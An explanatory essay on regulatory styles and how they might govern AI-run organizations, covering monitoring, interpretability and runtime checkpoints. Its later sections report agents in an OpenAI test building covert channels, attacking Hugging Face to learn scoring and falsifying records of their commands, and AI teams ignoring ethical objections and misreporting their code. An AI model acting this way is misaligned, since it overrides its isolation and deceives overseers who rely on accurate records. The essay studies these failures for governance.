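# Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based regulation as models for governing AI-run organizations

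## What are the main styles of regulation, and when does each work?

Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based regulation are three ways governments make organizations limit the harm they do. A prescriptive rule names the action, design or equipment that a firm must use or avoid. A performance-based rule sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule requires the firm to identify its own risks, plan against them, and check and revise the plan. A general duty to operate safely usually backs up these rules, and firms that breach it face penalties or lawsuits.

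Regulators developed these styles for food plants, chemical works, pipelines and oil platforms, all run by people. The same styles are the obvious starting point for regulating AI-run organizations, a new kind of organization in which AI agents make and carry out most operating decisions without routine human approval.

Building fires are a good hazard for comparing the styles of regulation, because lawmakers have tried every style on them. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates fire extinguishers prescriptively. Its *Portable fire extinguishers* standard requires employers to space extinguishers for ordinary fires of wood, paper or cloth so that no employee has to travel more than 75 feet to reach one, which an inspector can check with a tape measure.

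Bellevue, Washington, requires rail station exits to be able to clear a full platform in four minutes or less, and designers can meet that limit with wider stairs, more stairs or a different layout. The rule is mostly performance-based, though the city also sets a minimum exit width. Designers calculate the clearing time rather than test it in a real evacuation, so the result depends on the size of the crowd they assume. Seattle, which also sets a four-minute limit, has one method that assumes one person for every 7 square feet at stations near event venues or in dense neighborhoods, and one for every 15 square feet at outlying stations.

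In England and Wales, the *Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005*, as first made, instead puts a general duty on a "responsible person", who in a workplace is normally the employer, to keep employees safe from fire so far as is reasonably practicable. That person must assess the risks, keep the assessment up to date, and make arrangements for planning, monitoring and reviewing the precautions. For extinguishers, the Order requires only equipment appropriate to the building, its use and the number of people inside. It replaced a system of fire certificates. A warehouse owner in Leeds therefore has to work out how a fire could start and who it would endanger, while one in Ohio measures the distance to the nearest extinguisher.

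### The grid

*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) offers the clearest classification of these styles. It was written by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, after the federal pipeline regulator asked for a comparison of prescriptive and performance-based rules. The committee found both terms too muddled to use as categories, so it sorted rules along two dimensions instead. A rule can require a means (something the firm must do) or an end (something that must result). It can also target one contributor to the harm, which the committee called micro, or the harm as a whole, which it called macro.

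| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Prescriptive: install a particular type of valve; keep an extinguisher within 75 feet | Performance-based: hold sulfur dioxide emissions under a limit; be able to empty a building in a set time |
| **Macro** | Management-based: analyze threats, run a safety program, revise it at regular intervals | General duty or liability: keep the workplace free of recognized hazards; pay for an oil spill |

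The distinction between micro and macro regulation is unintuitive at first, and the National Academies chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* illustrates it with cars. To reduce road deaths, the US highway safety agency issues hundreds of separate micro standards for lights, brakes, stability and the like. To reduce fuel use, the same agency uses a macro standard, which sets an average for a carmaker's whole fleet and does not regulate weight or engine size. A required evacuation time counts as micro because slow escape is only one of the ways a fire kills people.

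Unlike the others, the general-duty cell contains no advance instructions. A firm learns what it should have done after something goes wrong and it has to pay. Fear of liability can still change behavior beforehand. In the committee's example, it can lead cleaners to put a warning sign on a wet floor, just as a prescriptive rule would have required.

Rules of the same type can differ as much as rules of different types. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) compares two performance standards for plants beside railroad tracks. The loose standard forbids vegetation that becomes a fire hazard or blocks the view, while the tight one requires vegetation to be kept at least three feet from the track. The loose standard leaves the railroad and the inspector to argue over what counts as a fire hazard, and the tight one is close to a prescriptive rule. Loose performance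 standards are very old. The Code of Hammurabi required the builder of a house to make its walls solid, without specifying how.

### What the labels hide

The term "performance-based" causes the most confusion. The US pipeline regulator applies it to its "integrity management" rules, which require an operator to set up a program to find, rank and repair defects in its pipes. These rules are management-based, because they don't require the operator to show that fewer pipes burst. The National Academies committee suspected that the rules were mislabeled because they are flexible. A firm can tailor its program, much as a firm under a true performance standard can choose its method. Connotations also play a part, because "prescriptive" tends to sound like a criticism and "performance-based" like praise.

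Management-based rules are rather prescriptive in the everyday sense of the word. They "literally tell firms how to manage themselves", according to the National Academies chapter. A firm must write a risk analysis even if it believes it could be just as safe without one. The committee also uses "goal-based" inconsistently, for management-based rules in one chapter and performance-based rules in another.

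Goal-setting regulation, as the British call it, spans two cells. It sets broad safety duties and requires the firm to show that it meets them, usually through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The duty belongs in the general-duty cell, and the planning behind the safety case belongs in the management-based cell. Britain's offshore oil regime took this form after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988. The English fire order also combines a duty to keep people safe with compulsory planning, but it doesn't require a safety case.

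Risk-informed regulation is a way of deciding what to require, and the requirement can take any form, so it does not add a fifth cell. The regulator treats calculated risk as one input, beside engineering judgment and safety margins. For example, if a calculation showed that blocked exits kill more people than missing extinguishers, a fire authority could require a minimum door width, a maximum evacuation time or a plan for keeping exits clear. Coglianese and colleagues report that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has taken up "risk-informed, performance-based" approaches, where the first term describes how the agency decides and the second describes the kind of rule it writes. The term "risk-based" is broader. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025), drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black, finds it applied both to setting standards of conduct by assessed risk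 and to tailoring the regulator's own conduct, and treats it more as a label for common features than as a discrete category.

### When each style works

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, set out conditions for choosing among the styles, starting from the stages of a firm's work. A firm plans, then acts, and its actions produce outputs, some of which (pollution, injuries, bad meat) affect other people. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage, prescriptive rules at the acting stage and performance-based rules at the output stage.

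The choice between styles of regulation matters only because finding things out is expensive. If information and enforcement cost nothing, the government could get the same result by writing a detailed rulebook and amending it for every new machine, by putting an exact price on every harm, or by reading every firm's plan and seeing at once whether it was any good. Coglianese and Lazer therefore asked which costs affect which style.

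A performance-based rule works only if the regulator can tell whether firms have met it, either directly or through a close proxy. Carbon dioxide emissions are easy to check because the regulator can calculate them from the fuel burned, without a detector on the chimney. Microbes in meat are harder to check because laboratories can test only a limited number of samples, and meat sometimes has to ship before the results come back.

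The other cost depends on how similar the firms are and how much they change over time. If most of them run similar operations on technology that changes slowly, the regulator can study the problem once, find a good method and require it of everyone. The more they vary, the more often the required method will be wasteful or useless in a given plant. Together, these two conditions give four combinations.

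| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms varied, or technology changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Result cheap to measure** | Performance-based or prescriptive. Both can work, but a performance-based rule usually costs less because each firm picks its cheapest method | Performance-based. One limit can cover firms that reach it in different ways |
| **Result costly to measure** | Prescriptive. The regulator can name one good method and check that firms use it | Management-based. The regulator can neither check the result nor name a method that suits everyone, so it makes each firm look for its own |

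Regulation can still work in the last cell because firms are well placed to learn about their own risks. Coglianese and Lazer assumed that a firm can generally find out how to prevent harm more cheaply than the government can, and that this advantage grows as firms become more varied. But a firm has no particular reason to pay for the search or share what it finds, so a management-based rule forces it to search. Whether the public gains depends on whether the regulator can make firms plan with the public in mind and then act on those plans, and Coglianese and Lazer described the benefits only as potential.

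There is less need for any of this when the regulator already has the knowledge. The pipeline cases in the National Academies study show regulators choosing different styles for different causes of failure. Steel pipe corrodes from the outside, engineers understand why, and a low-voltage current prevents it under a wide range of conditions, so American and Canadian regulators require the current. A pipe can also split under too much pressure. The pressure it can withstand depends on the steel, the wall thickness and how the pipe was made, so the American regulator supplies a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets the designer trade one factor against another. Excavators can also hit a pipe, and both the likelihood of that and the number of people who would die vary from a wheat field to a suburb. Operators must join a call-before-you-dig system, which is prescriptive, and must also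 write a damage-prevention program for their own route, which is management-based.

The committee added a condition that Coglianese and Lazer's two dimensions leave out, the capabilities of the regulator's own staff. At the time of the study, the US offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities. They could make over 20,000 inspections a year, sometimes several in a day, because they worked from checklists. Auditing a management system is different work, and Canada's energy regulator reported that, with the staff it had, auditing one operator could take nearly a year. A management-based rule may suit an industry and still fail because nobody at the agency can tell whether a plan is good or merely long.

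For these reasons the committee warned against choosing a style from a generic list of pros and cons. Its closing chapter, the National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, calls such lists "simplistic and often misconstrued" and says their claims are too often anecdotal, with little systematic research behind them. The details of a rule can reverse the usual strengths and weaknesses of its style. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted level of one exhaust pollutant by nearly 90 percent in 2007, most engine makers had only one available way to comply, so a performance-based limit meant to leave them a choice worked much like an order to fit catalytic converters. Prescriptive rules can also be flexible; OSHA, for example, lets an employer use fire hoses in place of extinguishers, and drops the extinguisher requirement for a workplace that has none if its written plans require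 everyone to leave when the alarm sounds. The committee advised regulators to consider combining styles, as all the regimes it studied already did.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply this reasoning to artificial intelligence and favor management-based regulation. They argue that AI systems are too varied and change too fast for fixed design rules or uniform performance tests, although a narrow product such as an AI-assisted brake could still take the ordinary brake test. They compare management-based rules to a dog's leash, which lets the animal roam but protects passers-by only while a human holds the other end. That condition matters here because Coglianese and Crum have in mind firms whose managers and engineers watch over the AI they build or use, and an AI-run organization may have hardly any such people.

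### What every style assumes about a firm

Every style of regulation assumes that someone in the firm knows the risks, can change the operation, can explain it to an inspector and will respond to the threat of a penalty, though some styles depend more than others on each of these four assumptions. If a fire inspector finds pallets stacked across an exit in an ordinary warehouse, one manager can probably say whether anybody saw the danger, have the pallets moved, explain why they are there and take the penalty if it happens again. The inspector would also need to find out who can do these things at a food distributor that ships 50,000 orders a day with 400 AI agents and one human owner.

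Management-based rules require the most knowledge from the firm, because they rely on it knowing better than the regulator what could go wrong. Prescriptive rules require less: an employer can place fire extinguishers at set intervals without understanding fire. But someone still has to know what is in the building, because OSHA's maximum distance to an extinguisher drops from 75 feet to 50 where a fire would likely involve flammable liquids.

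A firm's knowledge helps only if the firm has the power and the means to act on it. When the US pipeline regulator extended its management-based rules to local gas networks, many of the hundreds of small utilities affected protested that their few engineers could not build and run the required management system. According to the National Academies committee, they preferred plain instructions. A performance standard or a general duty requires at least as much capacity, because it leaves the firm to work out how to comply.

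Explanation matters most when the inspector has no checklist. British offshore inspectors spend days on a platform meeting workers and managers and watching them work, to see whether the operation matches its safety case. But prescriptive rules also depend on a person. OSHA requires employers to keep a record of each extinguisher's pressure test, signed by whoever did the test. The English fire order goes further by building its whole scheme around the "responsible person".

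Coglianese and Lazer worked out the deterrence assumption most fully. In their model, a firm under a management-based rule decides whether to plan, and then whether to carry out the plan. Planning costs C. Carrying out the plan brings a net payoff M, which may be negative. The firm learns M only by planning; before that, it knows only the expected value, E(M). The regulator sets an expected penalty P₁ for not planning and another, P₂, for planning but not carrying out the plan. It can raise either penalty by catching more offenders or punishing them more harshly.

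If a firm expects to gain more from acting than it spends on planning, it will plan without any rule. If the plan shows that acting would benefit the firm, it will also act without a rule. If the plan shows that acting would cause a loss, the firm will act only when the loss is smaller than the penalty for not acting. Coglianese and Lazer thought the most common case was the worst one, in which neither planning nor acting benefits the firm and the regulator needs one penalty for not planning and another for not acting.

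The model also shows how a penalty can backfire. If a firm sees a one-in-ten chance of finding a $1 million saving through planning, E(M) is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that planning will reveal a precaution that benefits only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to take it at a cost of $2 million, E(M) drops to minus $100,000. Unless P₁ is large enough, the firm will prefer not to plan, and a firm that has already planned will have a reason to hide what it found.

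General duties depend on deterrence alone, since they give no instructions that an inspector could enforce in advance. According to the National Academies committee, insurance, bankruptcy and legal caps on liability weaken deterrence by shrinking the loss that a firm expects to bear. The committee also noted that managers may discount an accident that they do not expect to happen while they are in the job.

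## What is an AI-run organization, and what in it can people not follow?

An AI agent is software that chooses and takes actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly this definition, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also defines agents partly by how little people oversee them. A firm can use agents without being AI-run, but it gradually becomes AI-run as people hand over more of its decisions to them.

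| Degree | What AI agents decide | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI staff | How to carry out a task | Who does what, and whether the work is good enough |
| AI teams | How to split up a job, and which agent checks the result | What the job is, and whether to accept the finished product |
| AI manager | Stock, prices, suppliers and staffing from day to day | The goal, the budget and a few reserved decisions |
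| AI company | Nearly everything, including what to bring to a person's attention | Whether to change the company's purpose or shut it down |

Organizations in the last two rows are AI-run, because agents make most of their operating decisions. The rows are a rough guide, since a firm can let an agent set every price and still require a person to sign every contract. Delaware and Argentina already have bills about AI-run companies.

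### Two small businesses with an AI manager

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic had its own AI model, Claude, run a small vending business in its office. Claude had to choose the stock, set prices and make a profit. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it found suppliers for specialty drinks the staff wanted. But it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month the business had lost money. At one point Claude offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told it it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

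Anthropic tried again later that year with newer models, better oversight tools and a second AI agent as "CEO", and the business did much better in the company's offices. The same system then went to the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The reporters had set out to manipulate it, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Good results among Anthropic's staff were therefore a poor guide to how it would do among people trying to exploit it. Andon Labs, the San Francisco startup that handled the machine's hardware and software, announced in September 2026 that it was opening up its platform.

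Andon Labs also opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna, in April 2026. Luna received $100,000, signed a lease, negotiated with suppliers and hired people, according to *World's first AI store manager*, a September 2026 episode from the broadcaster Kim Komando. In August, Luna "fired" an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder. That is a bad sign for any style of regulation that relies on firms to follow their own written plans.

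Pandey reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, but humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. The headlines therefore overstated Luna's authority. Luna manages stock and suppliers at Andon Market, but its role in dismissals is closer to that of an adviser.

The shop is also not much of a business so far. Slashdot's summary of the September visit reported no customers and fast-growing losses, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, could see no purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. The shop still had human employees when KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* came out on December 2, 2026, and by then Luna was running on Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models.

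### The food distributor

A determined person could check a shop run by one AI manager, but the food distributor, with its 400 AI agents and one human owner, would be too large for that.

The distributor is an invented company that supplies shops and restaurants. A managing agent sets targets and assigns work to the other agents, which buy stock, set prices, monitor the cold stores, plan routes and answer complaints. Contractors load and drive the trucks. The owner reads a daily summary and can change the targets or shut the company down. All numbers for the company are illustrative.

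### Why the owner cannot follow the work

The most obvious problem is that the agents make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to follow. If each of the distributor's 50,000 daily orders takes four decisions, the agents make 200,000 decisions a day. An owner who read one every ten seconds for eight hours would read 2,880, or about 1.4 percent. Reading the rest would take about 70 full-time people, which would remove much of the reason for using agents.

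Reading a random sample of decisions reveals common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. If four decisions a day are dangerous, the owner's sample will include one about every 17 days. The alternatives are to limit what agents can do or to have other software read everything. Blycha and colleagues describe an NVIDIA system that confines each agent to an isolated computing environment and can quarantine one that tries to leave. They also describe identity systems that establish which agent is acting and what it is technically permitted to do, but not who is legally responsible for it.

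The owner also can't be sure of the reasons behind the decisions they do read. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and for now reading this "chain of thought" is the simplest way to find out why an agent did something. But a model can leave out its real reasons, and the method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 to be much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey adds that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

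Interpretability research tries to get around this by examining the model's internal activity. One tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. An investigator using such a tool might notice that a routing agent that blamed a delay on traffic was also representing something about a failed refrigerator.

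However, researchers have lowered their ambitions for these tools. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how a model works, but Lindsey says this has proven difficult and the team now prioritizes work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses it in some of its working monitors, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defense. They also require access to the model's internals, which a food distributor that rents its models over the internet would not normally have.

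Even if the owner knew what an agent did and why, they might not be able to tell whether it was a good idea. Suppose the agent in charge of the cold stores changes the defrosting schedule based on a calculation about bacterial growth. An owner with a background in sales could read the whole calculation and still not know whether it was right. They could hire a microbiologist, or have a laboratory test the chicken, since checking a result is often easier than judging the method behind it. It would be cheapest to have a second AI agent review the first one's work. That would also help with the volume of work to review, but the owner would then have to trust the reviewer.

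### How well-behaved agents can make a badly behaved team

Developers train AI models to refuse harmful requests, but a team of them can be less careful than one working alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model by giving them the same jobs. "Aligned" here means that an agent's behavior fits its developer's published standards, which for Claude are in a document that Anthropic calls a constitution. When the study first appeared in April 2026, its title used "are" instead of "can be". The current wording is weaker and fits the results better.

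Ten of the twelve jobs were client requests to a simulated consultancy, each based on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. In one, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25 percent and pointed out that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and some minority communities. This request was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending. In each team, agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final proposal.

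The other two jobs were for a software team, in which a project manager divided up the work and coders approved each other's code. One was to build a system that recommends 50 news articles, chosen to get as many views as possible from a collection in which fake stories tended to get more views. The other was to build a system that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

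To make the comparison fairer, Shen and colleagues gave the single agent in the consultancy jobs the same list of roles and had it simulate a discussion among them before writing its proposal. They also gave the single coder extra rounds of work.

A panel of seven AI models graded the proposals from 1 to 7. They judged business value by criteria from consulting competitions, such as originality, cost savings and speed, and ethics by eight questions drawn from Claude's constitution, on topics such as discrimination and privacy. Shen and colleagues didn't need graders for the software, because they could run it on new data and count the views and fake articles, or the costs and missed cases of sepsis. They then converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1.

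The table shows the average score of the teams minus that of the single agents, for two versions of Claude.

| Job | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

Teams of Opus 4.1 agents did better on business and worse on ethics than a single agent in all three settings. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two settings and was unchanged in the third. The gaps with Claude Sonnet 4 were about as large as with Opus 4.1. The two OpenAI models showed no such general pattern. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini often couldn't format the emails its teams depended on.

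The grading could have exaggerated the consultancy result, because single agents refused more often and a refusal gets top marks for ethics. The business criteria also penalize a proposal that replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one. But refusals explain only about 22 percent of the ethics gap. On the original seven-point scale, single agents using Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, and 2.27 points higher when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals.

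Human raters also scored single agents higher than teams. Shen and colleagues paid crowdworkers to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, and to ignore cautious wording. They gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI graders. However, only one person rated each proposal, so there is no way to tell how much the raters would have agreed.

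Transcripts of the agents' work suggest two explanations. One is that dividing a job among agents also divides the responsibility for noticing what is wrong with it. Agents with broad roles in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow ones, such as financial projections or web searches, did their tasks without raising any. An agent working alone had to handle the whole request, and always considered its ethics explicitly.

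The food distributor could run into the same problem without any agent behaving badly. Suppose chilled chicken is safe for seven days. The buying agent accepts chicken up to three days old, the warehouse agent stores it for up to three days, and the routing agent allows up to two days for delivery. Each limit looks reasonable, but together they let the company deliver eight-day-old chicken. If no agent's instructions include the seven-day limit, customers could still get sick even when every agent follows its instructions.

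The other explanation is that agents who noticed a problem failed to stop it. In the consultancy, agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. In one of the software runs, a coder proposed a method that maximized misinformation, and a second coder approved it despite having written a more balanced method itself. Shen and colleagues found that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and sign off, so there appeared to be more oversight than there was.

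Two of their examples show the risk of regulating such a team through its paperwork. In the lending job, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer loans instead. A team recommended focusing on zip codes where households earn less than $45,000, and it responded to its members' ethical concerns by adding a plan to document business reasons for regulators. In the news job, one agent on the team wrote documentation that promised to minimize misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more misinformation they seemed to contain. Fake stories made up 88 percent of the team's recommendations, compared with 20 percent for a single agent in the same run. The code may have been a mistake, but an inspector who read only the documentation would have missed it either way.

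Shen and colleagues tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and several kinds of hierarchy, but changing how the teams were organized didn't help much.

The study is better evidence that this can happen than that it usually does. Shen and colleagues chose jobs in which profit and ethics conflict, and they say that other kinds of teams might behave better than single agents. The models are also well behind current ones. The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that better training of individual models can fix much of the problem, but the news job shows that a regulator can't rely on this. The regulator would have to test the whole team as well as its members.

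### What investigators could reconstruct afterwards

The agents in that study used channels the experimenters had given them, but in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test made their own. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they shared access to a software repository, and some of them noticed traces of the others there. They turned it into a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research reconstructed these events for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

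The agents had formed something like an organization of their own. One became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided up and passed on. They developed conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other's work, and some ruined their own chances in the test to gather information for the group. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored. An inspector who had asked OpenAI for a chart of how these agents worked together would have been told that they didn't work together.

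The investigators managed to reconstruct most of what the agents had done. OpenAI gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board, many of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators reassembled the fragments and traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts didn't include the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

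There was far too much material in the transcripts for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing in six days. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages, which were also hard to follow. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents doing the analysis also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators could not rule out that their agents were deliberately deceiving them, because the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the incident.

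In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record to show a different command from the one they had run. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but noted that a more skillful forgery would be harder to detect. The agents' written reasoning was more useful because they often discussed their plans openly in it. Investigators might learn less from newer models if, as Lindsey fears, those models leave more of their thinking unwritten.

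The investigation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them a much broader set, and the investigators substantially expanded and revised their report. They could not run the main model involved, and the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behavior.

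METR has said that a full investigation, including of the root causes, could take weeks or months, according to the news site The Decoder. If the food distributor kept operating during a one-month investigation, it would ship another 1.5 million orders before anyone knew what had gone wrong.

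## Can fixed rules govern an AI-run organization?

An inspector enforcing a prescriptive rule only has to compare what the firm did with what the rule requires, and doesn't need to find out why a group of agents did it, which can take weeks. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with driving. Under a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, drivers know in advance what they may do, and a speed camera can catch those who exceed it. If the law instead required a reasonable speed, each driver would have to decide what is reasonable, and an official would have to judge each case afterwards.

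Specific rules are the most common type of regulation, according to Schuett and colleagues. American biosafety standards, for example, specify where a laboratory puts its handwashing sinks. Such rules usually cost less to enforce, because officials rarely have to argue over individual cases, and they formally treat every firm alike. They also require little trust. A laboratory director who disagrees with the sink rule can still follow it, and an inspector can check by looking. This is useful when a firm consists of AI agents that may not give their true reasons.

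### The usual objections

A prescriptive rule works only if the regulator knows the right answer. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models. A lending model could still learn to discriminate by using zip codes, which correlate with race, so its developer would comply with the ban without ending the discrimination. The ban could even make things worse if it stopped developers from finding out that their models discriminate.

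Prescriptive rules also become outdated, and they work badly when firms differ. A 70 mph speed limit is too strict on an empty road in clear weather and too lax in fog. Firms may comply with the rules and stop thinking about the danger, or look for loopholes.

How quickly a rule goes out of date depends on what it regulates. A temperature limit written for human-run warehouses will still be valid when agents take over, because bacteria will grow in warm chicken at the same rate. A rule that required a particular way of training the agents might be out of date within a year. Coglianese and Crum criticize rules about AI itself, such as the EU AI Act's requirement on the statistical properties of training data, and their criticism applies much less to rules about food.

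### Checking every action

Software can check an AI-run organization's compliance more thoroughly than an inspector who relies on samples. Suppose 1 percent of the food distributor's orders, or 500 a day, leave the warehouse too warm. An inspector who opens 50 boxes at random has only about a 40 percent chance of finding one of them. But the distributor's agents can't release a truck or pay a supplier without sending a command to other software, so the firm can put a checkpoint there that tests every command against the rules.

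Writing a rule into an agent's instructions is much weaker than enforcing it in program code. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" requests, because nothing guarantees that the model will follow them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated work in airline customer service, a car's voice assistant and medical records. When the agents had the rules only in their instructions, they broke enforceable ones in 20 to 78 percent of tasks. Enforcing those rules in ordinary program code eliminated these violations. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as before, possibly because a blocked agent finds out what it did wrong and can try something else.

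*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of such a checkpoint. It intercepts each command and reduces it to three parts: the agent that issued it, the requested action, and the action's target. A separate program that contains no AI model compares those parts with the rules. If a rule permits the action, it goes ahead. If a rule forbids it, no rule mentions it, or the program fails, the action is blocked. Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, so checking the distributor's 200,000 daily decisions one after another would take about half an hour at most.

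The prototype can also attach duties to permissions and waive those duties. In one example, a bank's payment agent may not make a high-value payment without approval from the treasury. An approved payment creates a duty to report the transaction to the government within 15 days, unless the customer belongs to an exempt class. The software can reliably block a payment by refusing to pass on the command, but it can't make the agent file the report. It can only record the duty, track the deadline and alert someone if the report doesn't arrive.

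Putting such limits into the checkpoint also makes them harder to erode. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms relaxing an agent's limits little by little until it has far more power than anyone decided to give it. Raising a limit that is written into the checkpoint requires a visible change to the rules.

Some violations exist only in a sequence of actions. An agent may have permission to read a customer database and permission to send email, but reading the database and then emailing an outsider could be a leak. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore define a rule as a function:

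π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, P is everything it has done so far on the task, s is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared across all the firm's agents. The output is the probability that the action would break the rule, which is 0 or 1 for most rules. An ordinary access permission uses only A and the type of action. A rule that also uses P can stop the leak, and one that uses Σ can stop a violation spread over several agents. At the distributor, a shared record of the chicken's age could stop the delivery of eight-day-old chicken, which the buying, warehouse and routing agents would each have allowed, if somebody had written down the seven-day limit.

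A rule can also require a person's approval before an action is taken. But if 1 percent of the distributor's decisions needed approval, the owner would get 2,000 requests a day. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer under that kind of pressure may start approving requests without properly checking them.

The paper offers a framework rather than an experiment. One acknowledged gap is that the checkpoint works only if every action passes through it, and an agent that can write code may be able to bypass it. The agents that turned a software repository into a message board during OpenAI's test show that this is a practical worry. A firm that rents agents from an outside service may also get only a log of their actions, which can reveal a violation but not prevent it.

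### Turning written rules into working ones

Lawmakers write rules in words, and someone has to turn them into code. Hong and colleagues judged that fixed checks could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements in their three settings (74 percent). Of those 93, 88 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The share was lowest for medical records, at 34 of 57. An AI model wrote the medical records requirements, so they may not resemble what a hospital would ask for.

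The remaining requirements concerned things like tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. For example, one airline rule forbids agents from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A fixed check can't determine what counts as asking, so Hong and colleagues suggest an enforceable version that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is precise, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would have to reply again with the exact word.

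These were narrow jobs with a limited set of tools, the most favorable case for fixed rules. *ActPlane* (2026) examines the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give their coding agents, and reports that 74 percent of the statements depended on context that nobody could define in advance. Its solution is to let the agents write the detailed rules and have the operating system enforce them. A regulator that took this approach would let the regulated party draft its own rules, which is closer to management-based regulation.

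Even a clear written rule can pick up errors when it is converted into software. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had an AI model turn written policies for airline and retail customer service into automatic checks. About 37 percent of the draft airline rules and 13 percent of the retail ones were defective. In one case, the policy was to verify a customer's identity before doing anything else. The resulting check blocked every tool until the customer was verified, including the tools for verifying customers. A human clerk would probably have ignored such a rule or phoned a supervisor, but software would have applied it to every customer.

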